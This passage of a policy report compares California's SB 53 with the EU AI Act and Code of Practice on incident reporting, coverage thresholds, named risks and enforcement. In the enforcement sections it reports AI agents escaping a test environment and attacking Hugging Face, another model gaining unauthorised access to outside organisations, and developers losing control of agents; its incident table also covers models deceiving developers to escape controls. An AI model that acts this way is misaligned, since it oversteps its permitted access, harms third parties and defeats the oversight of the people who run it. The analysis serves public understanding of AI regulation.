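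| A model deceives its developer to escape controls | No separate deadline | 15 days, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk |

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, SB 53 requires the developer to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to provide updates on an incident at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

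SB 53 leaves out the working group's plan for widening the list of reportable incidents. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year to the definitions of a frontier model and its developers, but the law does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

#### What happens if someone steals a model?

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

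Suppose a criminal group copies the weights of a new frontier model, and the developer finds out on 3 March. The developer has signed the EU Code and is a large frontier developer under SB 53. Nobody has been hurt so far.

Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the company has to report the theft to the AI Office by 8 March. SB 53 does not require a report, because theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only when it results in death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it also covers only critical safety incidents.

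On 20 April the group uses the model to attack a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. The company learns on 22 April that its model was involved. It has until 7 May to tell the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an authority if other patients are in imminent danger. California could therefore receive its first report two months after the EU.

If the thieves had used the stolen model only to take money, the theft of the weights would not have been reportable in itself. The losses could have counted as harm from a catastrophic risk, but only if a single incident cost more than $1 billion and the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

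A company cannot take back a stolen copy of its model, so a warning is most useful before anyone gets hurt. The reporting gap exists partly because a late amendment limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The working group had recommended a narrow start, but it also noted that reporting systems in other fields collect near misses. The theft of a model that nobody has misused yet is a near miss of this kind.

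Even before the injury, SB 53 requires the company to publish its security practices and follow them. A member of its risk staff could tell the Attorney General if it failed to do so, but the state would depend on an employee coming forward.

### Do these measures reduce risk?

Some scholars warn of "transparency washing", in which companies disclose a great deal but change nothing else. The California Report agrees that disclosure alone does not repair or prevent harm. But it argues that public information lets journalists, researchers and civil society put pressure on companies alongside the government. It also says officials should have a concrete plan for analysing and acting on what companies disclose. This response is sensible but incomplete, because the report does not supply such a plan.

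The objection is stronger against SB 53 than against the Code. Signatories to the Code must set criteria for acceptable risk under Commitment 4 and use them to decide whether to go ahead with a model. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they assess and reduce risks, but sets no level of risk at which they have to stop.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that researchers do not yet know how to design documentation that reliably reduces risk as well as increasing transparency. It also says that incident reports need clearer links to measures that would prevent similar incidents.

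The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that evidence on how well risk management works in practice "remains limited", and that it was too early to judge the effects of the EU rules and SB 53. The evidence is limited partly because of a lack of incident reporting and monitoring. This supports the working group's case for reporting rules that produce evidence, even though nobody has shown that such rules make AI safer.

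There is better evidence about what companies promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper for SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. They used 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, that cover how companies identify, analyse, reduce and govern risks. They scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on each criterion, giving firm commitments higher scores than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it.

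Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33. Cohere scored lowest with 8 per cent, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. Almost none had a process for discovering unfamiliar kinds of risk, and seven scored zero on internal audit.

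The benchmark is deliberately demanding, and AI companies have had much less time to develop these practices than airlines. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which can differ from what they do. For example, xAI released Grok 4 without a document reporting its test results, although it had committed to sharing them. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third.

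Even so, the study exposes a weakness in SB 53. The law makes companies keep their commitments but lets them choose most of what they commit to. This gives them a legal reason to make their frameworks vaguer, because it is much harder to show that a company broke its word if it said only that it "may consider" pausing development than if it committed to pause at a particular test score. The Code's more detailed requirements leave less room for vague commitments.

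### Can one framework serve both regimes?

The California Report advises the state to take account of rules elsewhere and harmonise with them where appropriate, so that companies do not have to do the same work twice. SB 53 does this mainly with federal rules. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose standards for reporting incidents are equivalent or stricter, and developers can then meet SB 53's incident-reporting requirements by following it. Developers cannot use the EU Code in this way, and the option does not extend to SB 53's other requirements.

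A developer can write much of its safety framework once for both SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. Both call for an explanation of how the developer identifies dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects its weights and who in the company is responsible. To meet the Code, the framework would also have to set criteria for acceptable risk and cover harmful manipulation, which is not among SB 53's catastrophic risks. It would also have to explain how the company incorporates national and international standards, as SB 53 requires. The company could give the AI Office the full text and publish a version with justified redactions to comply with SB 53.

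The other paperwork is harder to combine. A Model Report for the AI Office could supply material for a Californian transparency report, but the company would have to prepare a public version. Incident reports go to different offices, and the definitions and deadlines differ. A company that applied the Code's shorter deadlines everywhere would usually report before California's deadlines, but it would still need to check whether the 24-hour rule applied and whether its models had behaved deceptively.

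## Which developers and risks are covered, and who enforces the rules?

Lawmakers usually use a threshold to decide which companies have duties to disclose, test and report. They set a fixed value for some quantity and place heavier duties on companies above it. For example, US banks with at least $250 billion in assets get closer supervision than smaller ones.

Most AI thresholds are based on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs. The AI Act's main threshold is 10^25 FLOP, and SB 53's is ten times higher, at 10^26. The California Report had advised against relying on a compute threshold alone.

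### How the working group would choose a threshold

Bommasani and colleagues describe four kinds of threshold, each with precedents outside AI:

| What the threshold measures | Possible use in AI | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Number of employees | US employers with ten or fewer workers are partly exempt from keeping injury logs |
| The cost | Computation or money spent on training | Some US plants need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year |
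| The model | Score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| The impact | Number of commercial users | The EU has extra rules for online platforms with 45 million monthly users |

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy starts from the principle that the threshold for covering developers should match the purpose of the law. Legislators who want to spare start-ups can exempt companies with few employees or little revenue. Legislators who want to prevent misuse should look at how models perform in tests of dangerous abilities.

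How practical a threshold is depends partly on when the figure can be known. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but it gets test results only once the model exists and usage figures only after release. By then it is too late to apply rules on how to collect the training data. It also matters whether people agree on how to measure the quantity and whether outsiders can check it. An earlier AI law in New York let companies decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and many showed no sign of complying.

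Training computation does fairly well on all three, but it is a poor guide to danger. Models that handle images or video need very different amounts of it from models that handle text, and better algorithms keep reducing the amount needed for a given ability. It also doesn't reflect how many people use a model, or the computation the model uses while answering questions, which has become more important. The working group concludes that if lawmakers use training computation at all, it may work best as an easy first filter to find developers that deserve a closer look.

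The group also warns against using ordinary measures of company size to decide which developers the rules cover. These measures would exclude firms like DeepSeek, a small Chinese company whose models compete with those of much larger rivals. They would also include big companies in other industries that are only trying out AI.

The group considers test results and impact more promising, but neither was ready for use, because experts had not agreed on which tests to trust and developers of open models often lack usage figures. The measures most closely tied to risk were therefore the hardest for legislators to apply in 2025.

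### The thresholds in the two laws

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the upper tier, where the systemic-risk duties apply. The model's provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is an exception.

The Commission can also place a model below the computation threshold in the upper tier, using criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. These include the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), the size of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of users. A scientific panel can alert the Commission to risky models below the threshold. The working group cites this approach as an example of flexibility. The approach is close to the group's own idea of using a threshold as a first filter, although a model above the EU's threshold stays in the upper tier unless its provider persuades the Commission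 otherwise.

SB 53 defines frontier models by training compute alone. A model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning, is a frontier model, and the company that trains it is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Officials cannot add a model to the law's coverage because of alarming test results or because it has millions of users.

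This departs from the group's advice on computation, since coverage depends on a single number. The revenue tier is easier to defend. It applies only to companies that have already trained a frontier model, so it doesn't cover a supermarket chain experimenting with AI. It also protects start-ups, and the group considered revenue suitable for that purpose. But revenue only indicates whether a company can afford to comply, and doesn't measure the danger of its model.

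Computation thresholds can miss models such as DeepSeek's R1. The company reported that V3, the model on which it built R1, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, and uses 37 billion parameters for each token. At a common estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of California's. R1's further training would have had to use about twice as much computation as V3's to reach even the EU threshold.

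SB 53 follows the advice more closely on updating its definitions. The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on them by 1 January 2027. It has to consider the working group's three questions: how early developers can know that the law covers them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify it. However, only the legislature can change the definitions, whereas the European Commission can amend the EU threshold itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object.

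### Three models under both laws

Suppose that three companies offer general-purpose models in California and the EU:

| Model | AI Act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 FLOP, from a small firm | Upper tier | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^26 FLOP, from a firm with $200 million in revenue | Upper tier | Covered, but not as a large developer |
| Below 10^25 FLOP, distilled and widely used | Lower tier, unless the Commission designates it | Not covered |

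The first firm has to meet the full set of EU duties, however few people it employs. It has no duties under California's SB 53, but it would become a frontier developer under that law if it used more than another 5 × 10^25 FLOP to continue training the same model.

The second firm has the same EU duties. In California it has only the duties that apply to every frontier developer, such as publishing transparency reports and reporting incidents, and does not need a safety framework. If a parent company with $400 million in revenue controlled it, their combined revenue would make it a large developer.

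SB 53's penalties apply only to large developers, so the state could not fine the second firm under that law for ignoring these duties. The attorney general might instead use California's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of another law as an unlawful business practice.

The third company made its model by distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can have much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Under the AI Act, its provider has only the lower-tier duties at first. But if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU can use the model, the Act presumes that it has a high impact on the market, and the Commission can consider this when deciding whether to designate it. SB 53 does not cover the model, however many people use it. The EU approach suits this case better, if the Commission notices the model and acts.

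### Which risks the laws name

The Code of Practice names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. SB 53 instead defines a single "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the things listed in the law.

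| Subject | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes, if the model gives expert-level help |
| Cyberattacks | Yes, including help for human attackers | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes, if the model evades its developer or user |
| Harmful manipulation of people | Yes | No |
| Murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model | Not named separately | Yes, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight |
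| Other large-scale risks | Yes, if the provider identifies them | No |

SB 53's numerical limits make it more predictable, but they apply to a "single incident" and so can miss harm spread across many incidents. If criminals used a model in a thousand separate frauds that each cost $5 million, the total loss would be $5 billion, but each fraud would fall far below the limit. The frauds would also fall outside SB 53's list because humans directed them. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar losses, so its signatories have to use more judgement.

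SB 53 also excludes information available in similar form from a source other than a foundation model, a provision that puts the working group's idea of marginal risk into law.

Both laws leave out most of the everyday harms that the working group found established evidence for, such as scams and biased output, though other laws may apply to them.

### Enforcement in the EU

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose AI through its AI Office. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it and require a provider to reduce risks. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

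The AI Office's first requests, in August 2026, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, reports that providers of upper-tier models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

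In October the Commission disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of its information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews story, links the requests to two incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

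Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents, partly because the Act excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers an experimental model that was supposed to stay in a closed environment but got out. This is less of a problem under SB 53, because a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model.

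The AI Office may also be understaffed. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a study in which the think tank Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission was expanding its staff when enforcement began.

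The AI Omnibus, a later package of amendments to the Act, delayed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The duties on general-purpose models were not delayed and remain in force. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child sexual abuse material.

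### Enforcement in California

Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. A court can order a large developer to pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity. Violations include failing to publish a required document, failing to report an incident, making false statements about catastrophic risk and failing to follow the developer's own safety framework.

A $1 million fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, though repeated violations would cost more. SB 53 also does not let the state inspect a model or take it off the market. A developer may worry more about bad publicity from a case than about the fine.

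In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI may have violated SB 53. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the group said OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one on loss of control. If OpenAI made that commitment in its safety framework, breaking it is the kind of conduct SB 53 was written to punish.

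#### The suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under laws older than SB 53. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses the company of developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two legal bases on its first page, the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's provision on public nuisance, which allows officials to stop activities that endanger the community. SB 53 is not one of them, but it could still support the case because the Unfair Competition Law covers breaches of other statutes.

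The complaint centres on the Hugging Face attack. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI has said it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The company also told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI removed safeguards from its experimental models and missed signs that agents had already escaped. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

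The older laws offer remedies that SB 53 lacks. The state wants a court order to stop the harm, the surrender of profits and $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). A single maximum penalty under SB 53 is 400 times that amount per violation, so the state is probably most interested in the court order, which could force OpenAI to change how it tests models.

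It is also unclear whether SB 53 would have applied to the attack. The complaint mentions no death or injury from the attack, so OpenAI may have had to report it only if it met the law's separate test for models that deceive their developer. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of its published framework.

The case supports the working group's view that existing authority can address harms from AI without new powers written for the technology. It also shows that this authority is of limited use without enough information. The working group expected officials to learn of harms through incident reports and then act under existing law. Attorney General Bonta says he did not have enough information because OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents, and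 refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI also says it has worked constructively with the attorney general and will continue to. The fact that other companies have the same problem doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, though it may make the suit seem unfair.

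Four days earlier, advocacy organisations had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Private groups cannot seek penalties under SB 53, but the older law also gives them a way to sue.

### Could federal law override SB 53?

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, a principle called pre-emption. In May 2025, Congress considered a bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Later that year, Congress considered adding a pre-emption clause to the annual defence bill. California Attorney General Bonta and 35 other attorneys general objected, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes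 FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. He also opposed an inquiry by the Federal Communications Commission into whether it could override state AI laws.

In December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect in January 2026 as planned. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by October 2026 companies had begun to adopt a federal safety framework that Trump laid out. That framework is self-regulatory, so it does not replace their duties in California.
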